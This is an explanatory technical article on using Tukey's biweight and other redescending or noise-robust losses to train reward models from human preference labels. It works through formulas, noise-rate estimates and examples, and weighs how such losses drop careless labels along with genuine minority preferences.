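# Redescending losses such as Tukey's biweight for human preference labels: how they discard noise and dissent, and what is lost

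## Preference labels, reward models and label noise

Developers of chat assistants train their language models partly on human judgements of which replies are better. A rater reads a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one. This choice is called a preference label. The developers use many thousands of labels to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any reply. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

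Raters make mistakes when they label preferences. Redescending losses, an old statistical remedy for bad data, give less influence to points far from the fitted model, and Tukey's biweight gives none to points beyond a cutoff. This would protect a reward model from careless labels, but it could also discard a careful label from a rater whose view few others share, since that label may be just as far from the fit. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how reward models learn from labels and how many of the surprising labels are wrong.

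### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for much of the later work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who passed a screening test and then ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the public HH-RLHF dataset, raters saw only two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Some datasets also record how strong the preference is. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters use a six-point scale, from one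 reply being "much better" to the other being "much better", and asked them to justify their choice in a sentence or two. They point out that automatic checks can replace raters in mathematics or code, but that no such check exists for whether a story is engaging.

To get from choices to scores, reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply to a prompt a score r, and it sets the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at

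P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that the rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The score difference is the log odds that the rater picks A. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every reply's score changes no probability, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift their scores until human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Each reply has one score, the same for every rater. If 30% of labels favour the lower-scoring reply, the formula can match that share, but it cannot represent whether the same people dissent every time or everybody wavers.

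Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. For a single label, the quantity to minimise is the logistic loss,

L(z) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the margin, the score of the reply the rater chose minus the score of the other. A negative margin means that the reward model ranks the pair the opposite way from the rater. The slope of the loss is σ(z) − 1. Its size, the pull of the label on the margin, equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, which is also the label's residual. Three margins are enough to see the pattern:

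| Margin | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

The label at −3 pulls about twenty times as hard as the label at +3, so one wrong label at −3 can cancel twenty correct ones at +3 if they all affect the same parameters in the same way. Below −3 the pull never falls, and it hardly grows because it can't exceed 1.

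Giving the largest weight to pairs with large negative margins is sensible when the labels are right, because those are the pairs on which the reward model most needs correcting. When a label is wrong, the same weighting pushes the model strongly towards the error. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that the "highly misranked" pairs get the largest weight and often include mislabelled ones.

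Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model itself on the logistic loss. The derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective, which favours high scores and penalises drift away from a frozen reference copy of the model. The best model under that objective implies a score for every reply:

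r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes reply y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the reference copy, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is a normalising term. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the margin between the two replies, and the developer can put what remains into the logistic loss. A reply has a high implicit reward when training has made the model more likely to write it than the reference copy was. The gradient contains the same factor as before, so DPO also gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model's current ordering of the replies.

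The harm from label noise depends on how many labels are wrong, so the noise rate in real datasets matters. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a large reward model, treated its preferences as the truth, corrupted them at set rates and ran DPO on a smaller language model for summarisation and dialogue. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the same model before DPO by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though even at 45% noise the trained model won more than half of the comparisons.

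### What a noise rate of 20 to 40 percent measures

Recent papers on robust preference training commonly put the share of noisy pairs at 20 to 40%. Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, cite Gao and colleagues for that range. Gao and colleagues define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice, and tabulate rates from earlier work. Only one entry in their table is for human raters, at 19 to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The others are for AI judges and reward models, such as 22% for an AI judge of summaries and about 36% for reward models on Meta's helpfulness and safety data.

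The human entry goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* measured how often two raters agreed, with no answer key to check them against. Two different people, drawn at random, agreed on 81% of MT-Bench votes when ties were left out and on 63% when ties counted. The range almost certainly comes from the corresponding disagreement rates, 19% and 37%. Zheng and colleagues counted the 58 raters, who were mostly graduate students, as experts. Gao and colleagues wrongly describe them as crowd workers. Another result from the study bears on error. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%.

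The laboratories also report agreement rates, and theirs fall in the same range. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and 72.6% of the time in the InstructGPT work of Ouyang and colleagues. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each of 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale, and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. That figure is not comparable with the others because a scale that allows ties gives raters more ways to differ.

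Even if every disagreement came from a mistake, the disagreement rate would overstate the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose each pair has a right answer and each rater misses it independently with probability e. Two raters then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so the InstructGPT disagreement rate of 27.4% would correspond to an error rate of about 16%.

Mistakes probably don't account for all of the disagreement, because agreement also depends on the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. A more likely explanation for that gap than carelessness is that raters weigh the two qualities differently. Agreement also depends on which group the raters belong to. On the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where both experts agreed with each other and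 both crowdworkers did too, Jha found that the two groups gave different labels on 23.6% and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

Other evidence points towards plain unreliability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each rater gave on pairs of similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset built to include raters from many countries, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs, though some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the summaries, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed oversights, but it may also have led researchers with different standards to adopt a common one.

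A newer dataset may show high agreement because its builders removed the disagreement first. Cohen's kappa measures agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial annotations. It rose to 0.706 after the builders kept only the three raters who agreed most on each sample and added rounds of human review. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa is 0.89, after Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also kept the three closest ratings and dropped any pair on which those three were more than two points apart. They said such pairs were either too subjective or ones where raters had missed something important, and the filter removes both kinds without distinguishing them.

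### Disagreement with a model, and a small audit

Another kind of estimate compares the labels with reward models' scores. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the data differently each time, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative on about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher, even though they had trained on those labels. The researchers then had GPT-4 label a validation set. Its labels matched the originals on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Some of the lowest-margin labels look like plain errors. In one pair, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test. One reply gives several sound strategies and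 the other is "That's a tough one", but the label favours the second, with an average margin of −5.86.

So a strongly negative margin carries information about a label. But the 25% is the rate at which labels disagree with reward models, and the check measures agreement with another model, GPT-4. If GPT-4 and the ten reward models lean towards the same majority taste, a label that reflects a minority rater's taste would disagree with all of them.

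The closest thing to a human audit is much smaller. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their own laboratory relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two options that the original raters lacked, "both are good" and "both are bad". The majority of relabellers contradicted the original label on 25% of the pairs and judged both replies bad on another 25%. With only 160 pairs, sampling error alone makes each figure uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction. The relabellers also agreed with each other only moderately (Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.46), so their majority vote is not a very reliable standard for checking the original labels.

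Yeh and colleagues also read the relabellers' notes to find out why labels were unreliable. Among the pairs on which the three relabellers disagreed, they attributed 2% to mislabelling, 28% to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria, and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. In one pair, a user wants more things to do in San Diego; one reply suggests Legoland and the zoo, the other shopping and craft beer. Greater care would not make raters agree on this pair. However, the breakdown leaves out pairs where the new majority contradicted the original label, which is where outright mistakes should be most common, so the confirmed error rate in HH-RLHF is still unknown. Later papers are less cautious. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite the relabelling and the vote of ten reward models together as grounds for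 concern that the dataset contains "more than 25% of noise".

### From disagreement to flipped labels

Papers that treat disagreement as noise tend to model it as flip noise, in which a true preference exists and the label reverses it with some probability. Wang and colleagues (2026) assume a single flip rate below one half for the whole dataset. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists rater disagreement, ambiguity and labelling errors as separate sources of noise, then represents all of them by the probability that a label reverses the true order. That probability is constant in one version of the model and rises in the other as the two replies get closer in quality. Because both versions assume a true order, neither can represent two raters who disagree and are both right.

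The experiments make the same assumption. In a typical one, *PLC-DPO* (2026) randomly swaps the chosen and rejected replies in 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the pairs in a public dataset, then trains every method on the same corrupted copy. The original labels, which the experiment counts as correct, come from GPT-4's ratings rather than from human choices. Each swap reverses one of these labels, so a method that learns to ignore the swapped labels deserves its better result. But ignoring labels because the model gives them low probability requires a reason to think they are wrong. The deliberate swaps provide that reason in the experiment, and a developer working with real human choices has to find it elsewhere.

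## Tukey's biweight and how it rejects a rating or a comparison

Statisticians developed redescending losses for measurements, where an extreme value often means that an instrument failed or someone miscopied a number. These losses carry over easily to numerical ratings. They are harder to apply to preference labels, because a label records only which reply the rater chose, not a number that could be far too high or too low.

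### From contaminated data to the biweight

The biweight comes from the American statistician John Tukey. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) traces much of robust statistics to a paper Tukey published in 1960. Tukey took data from a normal distribution and mixed in a small share from a second one with the same mean and three times the spread. On purely normal data, the standard deviation is the most precise measure of spread, and the average absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient. Once about two values in a thousand come from the wider distribution, the average absolute deviation becomes the more efficient of the two. Contamination that light is very hard to see in the data, so an analyst can't rely on noticing when the standard deviation does badly.

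Peter Huber proposed a general remedy, the M-estimator, in 1964. It is the value T that minimizes the total loss Σ ρ(xᵢ − T), where xᵢ − T is the residual and the analyst chooses the loss ρ. Squaring the residual gives the mean, and taking its absolute value gives the median. The Huber loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones.

At Princeton in 1970–71, Tukey, Huber, Frank Hampel and three colleagues tested more than 60 ways of estimating a centre on simulated data. For that study, Hampel designed estimates in which an observation's influence rises, levels off and then returns to zero as the observation moves away from the centre. He also introduced the word "redescending". Tukey proposed the biweight shortly afterwards, and in 1974 he and Beaton explained that the "bi-" refers to the outer exponent of 2 in the weight formula. Some software calls this function the "bisquare".

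### The formulas and the choice of cutoff

Let T be the estimated centre of the data and s a measure of their typical spread. The residual of a data point x, in units of that spread, is u = (x − T)/s. For a cutoff c, the biweight has

- loss ρ(u) = (c²/6)[1 − (1 − (u/c)²)³],
- influence ψ(u) = u(1 − (u/c)²)²,
- weight w(u) = (1 − (u/c)²)²,

as long as u lies between −c and c. Beyond the cutoff the loss stays at c²/6, and the influence and the weight are both zero.

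The influence ψ is the slope of the loss, which is the pull of the data point on the estimate. For any M-estimator, the influence function (the rate at which the estimate changes when a small fraction of data arrives at a given value) is proportional to ψ. The weight is ψ divided by u. It gives the share of its squared-error pull that a data point keeps. The table compares the pull of one data point under three losses, with the constants that Koller and Mächler, in *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase*, list for a widely used package in the R language:

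| Residual u | Squared error | Huber loss (k = 1.345) | Biweight (c = 4.685) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.911 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.345 | 1.337 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.345 | 1.044 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.345 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.345 | 0 |

Under squared error, a value's pull on the estimate grows without limit as the value moves further away, so one extreme value can shift the mean by any amount. The Huber loss caps the pull at k. The biweight stays close to the Huber loss for the first two units of spread, and then its pull weakens. Weisstein's *Tukey's Biweight* puts the peak of the pull at c/√5, which is 2.1 units when c is 4.685.

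The cutoff c = 4.685 is chosen to make the biweight 95% efficient when the errors are normal. In that case the mean is the most precise estimate, and any method that reduces the weight of distant points loses some precision. In large samples the biweight's variance is about 1.05 times that of the mean, so it needs about 5% more data to be as precise. The median is 64% efficient. The Python library statsmodels uses 4.685 as its default, so many users probably never choose a cutoff.

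A larger cutoff loses less efficiency on clean data but protects less against bad data. Kafadar (1983), in *The Efficiency of the Biweight as a Robust Estimator of Location*, measured this tradeoff on simulated samples. In samples of 20 normal values, a cutoff of 4 lost 3.6% of the attainable efficiency and a cutoff of 9 lost 0.2%. When one of the 20 values came from a distribution with ten times the spread, a cutoff of 4 lost 7% and a cutoff of 9 lost 27%. Kafadar recommended cutoffs between 4 and 6. These simulations measure how efficiently the biweight estimates the true centre of a symmetric distribution, so they assume that the value from the wider distribution carries no information of its own.

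Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, calls the biweight more arbitrary than Hampel's estimates and guesses that it became popular because its curve looks smoother and simpler. He also objects that a rating's pull falls too steeply on its way back to zero. At about 3.6 units of spread, the pull falls by 0.8 units for each further unit. Hampel's version lets the analyst set this slope. Koller and Mächler mention 0.5 as a common recommendation but use one third. Where the slope is steep, a small change in a rating or in the estimated spread can greatly change the rating's pull. Huber concedes that the flaw might be negligible to someone who only uses the method.

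### Ten raters, three of whom disagree

Suppose ten raters score the same reply from 0 to 100. Seven of them give 78, 80, 80, 81, 82, 83 and 85, and the other three give 20, 22 and 25. The mean is 63.6, which is more than 14 points from every rating. The median is 80.

The biweight needs a measure of spread to determine which ratings are far away. The standard deviation is a poor choice because the three low ratings inflate it to 28.6 points, which would put the cutoff at 134 points, wider than the whole scale. The usual choice is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The distances of the ten ratings from the median are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 55, 58 and 60, and their median is 2.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation on normal data and gives s = 3.71. The cutoff is then 4.685 × 3.71, or about 17.4 points.

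The next step is iterative reweighting. The procedure starts at the median, computes each rating's weight from its distance to the current centre, and takes the weighted average as the new centre:

T_new = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The procedure repeats this until the centre stops moving. When the centre starts at 80, the two ratings of 80 get a weight of 1, the rating of 85 gets 0.84, and the three low ratings get exactly zero because they lie 55 points or more away. The first weighted average is 81.19, and the procedure settles at 81.27. The plain mean of the seven high ratings is 81.29, so the biweight gives almost the same result as deleting the three low ratings and averaging the rest.

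The Huber loss gives 79.0 with the same measure of spread. Each low rating then has as much influence as a rating 5 points below the centre, and together the low ratings reduce the result by a little over two points. If the rater who gave 20 had given 0, the mean would fall by two points and the other three estimates would not change. A developer can therefore limit the effect of extreme ratings while still counting every rater.

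#### The starting point

The biweight's loss levels off, so the total loss can have more than one low point. If the procedure starts at 22 with the same measure of spread, the seven high ratings lie beyond the cutoff and get zero weight, while the three low ones lie within it. The estimate then settles at 22.3, which reverses the verdict on the reply even though the data and formula are the same. If the procedure starts anywhere between 43 and 60, all ten ratings lie beyond the cutoff and the formula divides zero by zero.

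The total loss is lower at 81.3, where three ratings incur the maximum loss, than at 22.3, where seven do. But the procedure moves to a nearby low point without comparing the two solutions. In *SHIFT*, a method for estimating how an outcome depends on a dose, Uehara (2026) notes that reweighting can likewise settle on a cluster of outliers if the initial measure of spread is too small. To avoid this, Uehara starts with a very wide cutoff, which makes the loss almost quadratic, and shrinks it in stages. On the ten ratings, this would start near the mean of 63.6 and move up to the seven high ratings as the cutoff narrowed. The result would then reliably favour the larger group instead of depending on the starting point.

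#### Unity in the majority

The cutoff is just under seven times the MAD, and the MAD depends mostly on how closely the majority agrees. If the three low raters give the same scores as before but the other seven give 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 95 and 100, the MAD rises from 2.5 to 17.5 and the cutoff from 17 points to 122. Every rating now counts, and the low ones keep between 74 and 79% of full weight. The biweight estimate is about 65, close to the mean of 63.2.

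The three dissenters regained their influence because the other raters stopped agreeing with each other, not because they changed their scores or took more care. At the other extreme, if six of the ten raters give exactly 80, the MAD is zero, and a rating of 79 is infinitely many MADs from the median. Judging a value by how closely the others agree makes sense for measurements, since a tight cluster shows that the instrument is precise and makes a distant reading suspicious. But raters can also agree closely because they have similar backgrounds or followed the same instructions, and then their agreement is weaker evidence that a dissenter made a mistake.

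#### A fourth and a fifth dissenter

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean in large samples and 50% for the median. The biweight comes close to 50% when it starts from the median and uses the MAD. In the example with ten ratings, if the rater who gave 78 gives 24 instead, four of the ten ratings are low. All four have zero weight, and the result rises slightly to 81.8 because the majority has lost a rating from its low end. If one of the raters who gave 80 then switches to 23, the raters split evenly. The median falls to 52.5, the cutoff widens to 205 points, and all ten ratings count. The biweight then gives 52.5, a drop of 29 points.

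A high breakdown point protects the majority's answer from a minority of any size, whatever the minority's reasons for disagreeing. If the three low raters had noticed a factual error that the other seven missed, the result would be the same. Huber thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using methods with a breakdown point below 5%.

### What statisticians do with a rejected value

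The inventors of these methods expected analysts to think about the data they dropped. According to Huber, Tukey thought it perfectly proper to use classical and robust methods side by side and to worry only when their answers differed enough to matter. The analyst should then think hard. On the ten ratings, the mean and the biweight differ by almost 18 points, which is plainly enough to matter.

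Kafadar (1983) gives an example of that kind of thinking. Three of the purity readings from ten ampoules of a chemical looked odd, and Kafadar considered possible causes before calculating the biweight. The low reading came from the first ampoule measured, so the equipment may have had a problem that day. The lowest and highest readings came from sets filled one after the other, so something may have gone wrong during filling. The biweight then gave those three readings less weight than the other seven. This hardly changed the result, but Kafadar advised analysts to examine the data more closely whenever the mean and the biweight differ substantially. In their slides *Introduction to robust statistics*, Atkinson and Riani (2015) give the general rule that analysts should always check outliers. Outliers may be wrong, or they may be correct and informative, for instance because they come from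 an identifiable subset of patients in a medical study.

A developer could check rejected preference labels in the same way, by having new raters look at them. But a training run that uses the biweight doesn't include this step unless somebody adds it, and in a dataset of many thousands of labels, there may be many rejected ones to check.

Tukey's mentor Charles Winsor held, as Kafadar relates in the later article, that the size of a wild value is untrustworthy but that its direction, high or low, still deserves attention. The Huber loss follows this principle by keeping a distant rating's direction and discarding only its excess size, while the biweight discards both size and direction. The difference is moderate for ratings (79.0 versus 81.3) but much larger for preference labels, because a label contains only a direction.

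### The residual of a comparison

A rating of 20 is far from a rating of 80 whatever any model predicts. A label that favours reply B over reply A is not far from anything until a reward model has assigned a probability to that choice. For a label with margin z, the residual is

q = 1 − σ(z).

This is also the label's pull under the logistic loss. The residual is close to 1 only when the model is confident of the opposite choice, so an outlier among preference labels is a label that contradicts a confident model. The biweight version replaces the logistic pull with

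pull = q(1 − (q/c)²)² when q is below c, and 0 otherwise,

where the cutoff c is now a number below 1. The loss with this slope is the integral of (1 − (t/c)²)²/(1 − t) from t = 0 to t = q, and it stays constant once q passes c. If c grows without limit, the integral becomes −log(1 − q), which is the ordinary logistic loss. A designer could also put q straight into Tukey's formula for ρ. That version has the same cutoff, but the chain rule multiplies its pull on the margin by a further q(1 − q).

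With a cutoff of 0.9, the model rejects any label to which it gives a probability of 10% or less, which corresponds to a margin of −2.2 or lower:

| Margin | Residual q | Pull, logistic loss | Pull, biweight (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.239 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.085 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.002 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0 |

The biweight treats labels that agree with the model almost as the logistic loss does, but labels that contradict the model lose most of their pull long before the cutoff. At a margin of −1, the model still gives the rater's choice a 27% chance, but the label has already lost 88% of its logistic pull. As before, the pull peaks at a residual of c/√5, which is 0.40 here and below 0.45 for any cutoff below 1. The strongest pull therefore always goes to labels that the model already mildly agrees with, and every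 label that contradicts the model's ordering is past the peak.

The standard constant, 4.685, doesn't help in choosing c. A residual can't exceed 1, so a cutoff of 4.685 would never reject a label, and even the most surprising label would keep 91% of its weight. Statisticians sometimes divide the residual of a yes-or-no outcome by its standard deviation, √(σ(z)(1 − σ(z))). On that scale, 4.685 would reject labels to which the model gives a probability below about 4.4%. But 4.685 was chosen to give 95% efficiency with normal errors, and a label with only two possible values doesn't have normal errors. The developer therefore has to decide directly how low a label's predicted probability must be for the loss to reject it.

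### How a model's confidence replaces agreement

In the example with ten ratings, the raters all scored the same reply and the cutoff came from their scores, so a rejected rating disagreed with other people's ratings of that reply. A preference dataset may contain only one label for a given pair. The model's confidence about that pair then comes from generalising from other raters' labels on other pairs, so the loss can reject the label as an outlier even though nobody else has compared the two replies.

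As with the ten ratings, close agreement makes dissent easier to reject. If 19 of 20 raters prefer reply A and the model reproduces that share, it gives the twentieth rater's choice a probability of 5%. The residual is then 0.95, so a cutoff of 0.9 removes the label. If 16 of the 20 prefer A, each dissenting label has a residual of 0.8, which is within the cutoff, and keeps about 4% of full weight.

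The effect of the loss also depends on the model's starting point. A reward model whose scores all begin close together gives nearly every choice a probability of 50%, so every label starts with the same weight. Labels that share a pattern move the model first. As its confidence grows, labels that go against the pattern lose weight, which lets its confidence grow further. If the developer instead starts from a model that is already confident, such as one trained on earlier data, labels that contradict it may have zero weight from the first step. New raters who disagree with the old ones would then have little chance of correcting the model on those pairs.

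Confidence can also rise without new evidence about which reply is better. Suppose a label has a margin of −1.5 and a residual of 0.82, and further training doubles every score. The replies stay in the same order, but the margin is now −3 and the residual is 0.95, which is beyond the cutoff. An overconfident model therefore rejects more labels than a well-calibrated one that ranks every pair the same way. Ratings do not have this problem, since doubling every score would double the MAD and the cutoff along with the distances.

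### Exact rejection and fading influence

Statisticians disagree slightly about which losses count as redescending. Koller and Mächler reserve the word for losses, like the biweight, whose influence is exactly zero beyond a finite rejection point. They call a loss "weakly redescending" if its influence only tends to zero. Uehara uses "redescending" for both kinds.

The influence of the Welsch loss, u·exp(−(u/k)²/2), fades without ever reaching zero, but it falls so fast that the three low ratings, which lie more than 15 units of spread from the centre, would have almost no effect. The Cauchy loss, with influence u/(1 + u²), fades much more slowly, and each of the three would keep about 0.4% of full weight. Whether a loss has a cutoff is therefore a poor guide to how much a single distant data point counts.

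The distinction matters when there are many such points. Squared error on the model's probability, q²/2, has no cutoff, and its pull on the margin is q²(1 − q), which fades as q approaches 1. At a margin of −3 that pull is 0.043 per label, compared with 0.953 for the logistic loss. A thousand labels at that margin would have a combined pull of 43, which could reverse the model's prediction. Under the biweight with a cutoff of 0.9, their combined pull is zero, however many there are. Only labels elsewhere in the dataset could bring them back within the cutoff, by making the model less confident.

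Exact rejection has the practical advantage of producing a definite list of discarded labels, which a developer can inspect, count by rater and sample for a second opinion. When influence only fades towards zero, the weights still rank the labels, but the developer has to choose a threshold to get such a list. Uehara's method returns weights of this kind, and on simulated data with sudden jumps it identified the planted outliers with an average F1 score of about 0.96 (F1 combines the share of flagged points that are outliers with the share of outliers flagged, and 1 is perfect). Uehara also warns that extreme outcomes that cluster at particular doses may be part of the real response, and that rejecting them by rule then involves a judgement the analyst should know about.

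No published reward model seems to use Tukey's biweight, but several published losses for preference training have a similar effect. They reduce a label's influence on training as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong.

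## Reward-model losses that ignore confident disagreement

The published losses that work like the biweight come from two main ideas. One is to build an assumed rate of reversed labels into the likelihood. The other is to use a loss whose values at opposite margins always add up to the same number.

### Building the flip rate into the likelihood

Under flip noise, which reverses each label with a probability η below one half, the observed label has probability (1 − η)σ(z) + ησ(−z), and maximum likelihood gives the loss

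L(z) = −log[(1 − η)σ(z) + ησ(−z)].

Let p stand for σ(z), the probability that the model gives to the rater's recorded choice. The expression in square brackets becomes η + (1 − 2η)p. It never falls below η, so the loss levels off at −log η, much as the biweight's loss levels off at its cutoff. Since the slope of p is p(1 − p), the chain rule gives

pull = (1 − p) × (1 − 2η)p / [η + (1 − 2η)p].

The factor 1 − p is the ordinary logistic pull. To interpret the fraction, note that reversing labels at rate η has the same effect as having raters toss a coin with probability 2η, because half of the tosses give the right label anyway. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability that this label was a considered answer rather than a coin toss. When the margin is very negative, p is close to zero and the label is far more likely to have come from a coin toss. The pull is then roughly (1 − 2η)p/η,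 which goes to zero with p.

| Margin | Pull, logistic loss | Pull, η = 5% | Pull, η = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.326 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.601 | 0.232 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.439 | 0.119 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.107 | 0.020 |

The pull peaks at a margin of −1.5 when η is 5% and at −0.7 when η is 20%. Far below that margin, the pull shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time the margin falls by one more unit. It never reaches zero, so the loss is only weakly redescending in Koller and Mächler's terms.

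A correction for reversed labels doesn't have to redescend. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare the gradients of two earlier versions of DPO that assume a single flip rate η. Conservative DPO (cDPO) trains on a mixture of the recorded label and its opposite, and its pull is the logistic pull minus η. Robust DPO (rDPO) adjusts the loss so that its average over noisy labels equals its average over clean ones, and its pull is the logistic pull plus η/(1 − 2η). With η at 20%, a label at a margin of −3 has a pull of 0.75 under cDPO and 1.29 under rDPO, but only 0.12 under the flip-noise likelihood. All three start from the same noise model, but cDPO and rDPO combine the losses of the two possible labels in fixed proportions, while the likelihood combines their probabilities before taking the logarithm. Therefore, only the likelihood uses the model's prediction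 to estimate how likely it is that a particular label was reversed.

### A 10 percent chance of a random answer

This likelihood predates chat assistants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train reward models for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, which corresponds to η = 5%. They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate, however large the difference in reward. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the error rate approaches zero as that difference grows, and a label at a margin of −8 has a probability of about 1 in 3,000. With the 10% assumption, no label has a probability below 5%.

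Christiano and colleagues don't discuss outliers, but their assumption gives an early deep reward model a redescending loss, with the pull shown in the η = 5% column. They list the assumption among several changes they found helpful in early experiments. Their published ablations remove other parts of the method one at a time, but none removes this assumption.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, later tested whether allowing for random answers improves predictions of human preferences. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about clips of a delivery game on a grid, and predicted those preferences from the game's known rewards. They tried three models of how people judge a clip, each with and without a chance of a random answer, which they fitted to the data. The three models' prediction losses on held-out data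 were 0.620, 0.573 and 0.548, and adding the chance of a random answer did not change them to three decimal places.

Knox and colleagues' screening of participants may explain this result. They started with 143 people, dropped 58 who did badly on a comprehension survey, and then dropped 35 more who had at least once preferred a clip in which the vehicle hits a sheep, which the game penalises heavily. The sheep rule removes people who made the kind of glaring error that the random-answer assumption is meant to absorb. The test suggests that the assumption adds little after strict screening, but does not show whether it helps with unscreened raters.

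### The Unbiased Reward Model loss

The Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, is

L(z) = −log[(e^z + a) / (e^z + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η).

Wang and colleagues derive the URM loss by working out how noisy labels distort an ordinary reward model and then inverting the distortion. The fraction in the loss equals σ(z) + aσ(−z), which is the flip-noise probability divided by 1 − η. The URM loss therefore differs from the flip-noise likelihood only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient. Apart from the derivation, the main change since 2017 is the size of η. Wang and colleagues tried values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for a, which correspond to flip rates of 29, 38 and 44%, and they recommend 0.8. At that setting the pull peaks at a margin of −0.11, so almost every label that contradicts the model's ordering is past the peak, as with the biweight. The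 peak is only 0.056, so they also offer α-URM, which multiplies the loss by a constant to raise the peak to 1.

Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the share of wrong labels, η, is harmless, even with a seemingly extreme value such as 44%. The proof assumes that one reply in each pair is better with probability 1, a premise they describe as standard practice. Every label for the other reply is then an error. If 20% of the labels on a pair are errors, the expected loss is 0.8L(z) + 0.2L(−z). For any assumed η of 20% or more, this loss keeps falling as the margin z grows, so the best margin is infinite, which is correct when the preference is certain.

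They illustrate this by drawing labels for a single pair in proportions of 80 to 20. A model trained with the ordinary loss learned a probability of 80% for the majority's choice, which they count as bias, while the URM loss pushed the probability towards certainty whether they assumed a flip rate (η) of 20% or 40%. If the 20% had come from raters who really preferred the other reply, the 80% estimate would have been right, and the URM loss with η set to 20% or more would have erased those raters' preference.

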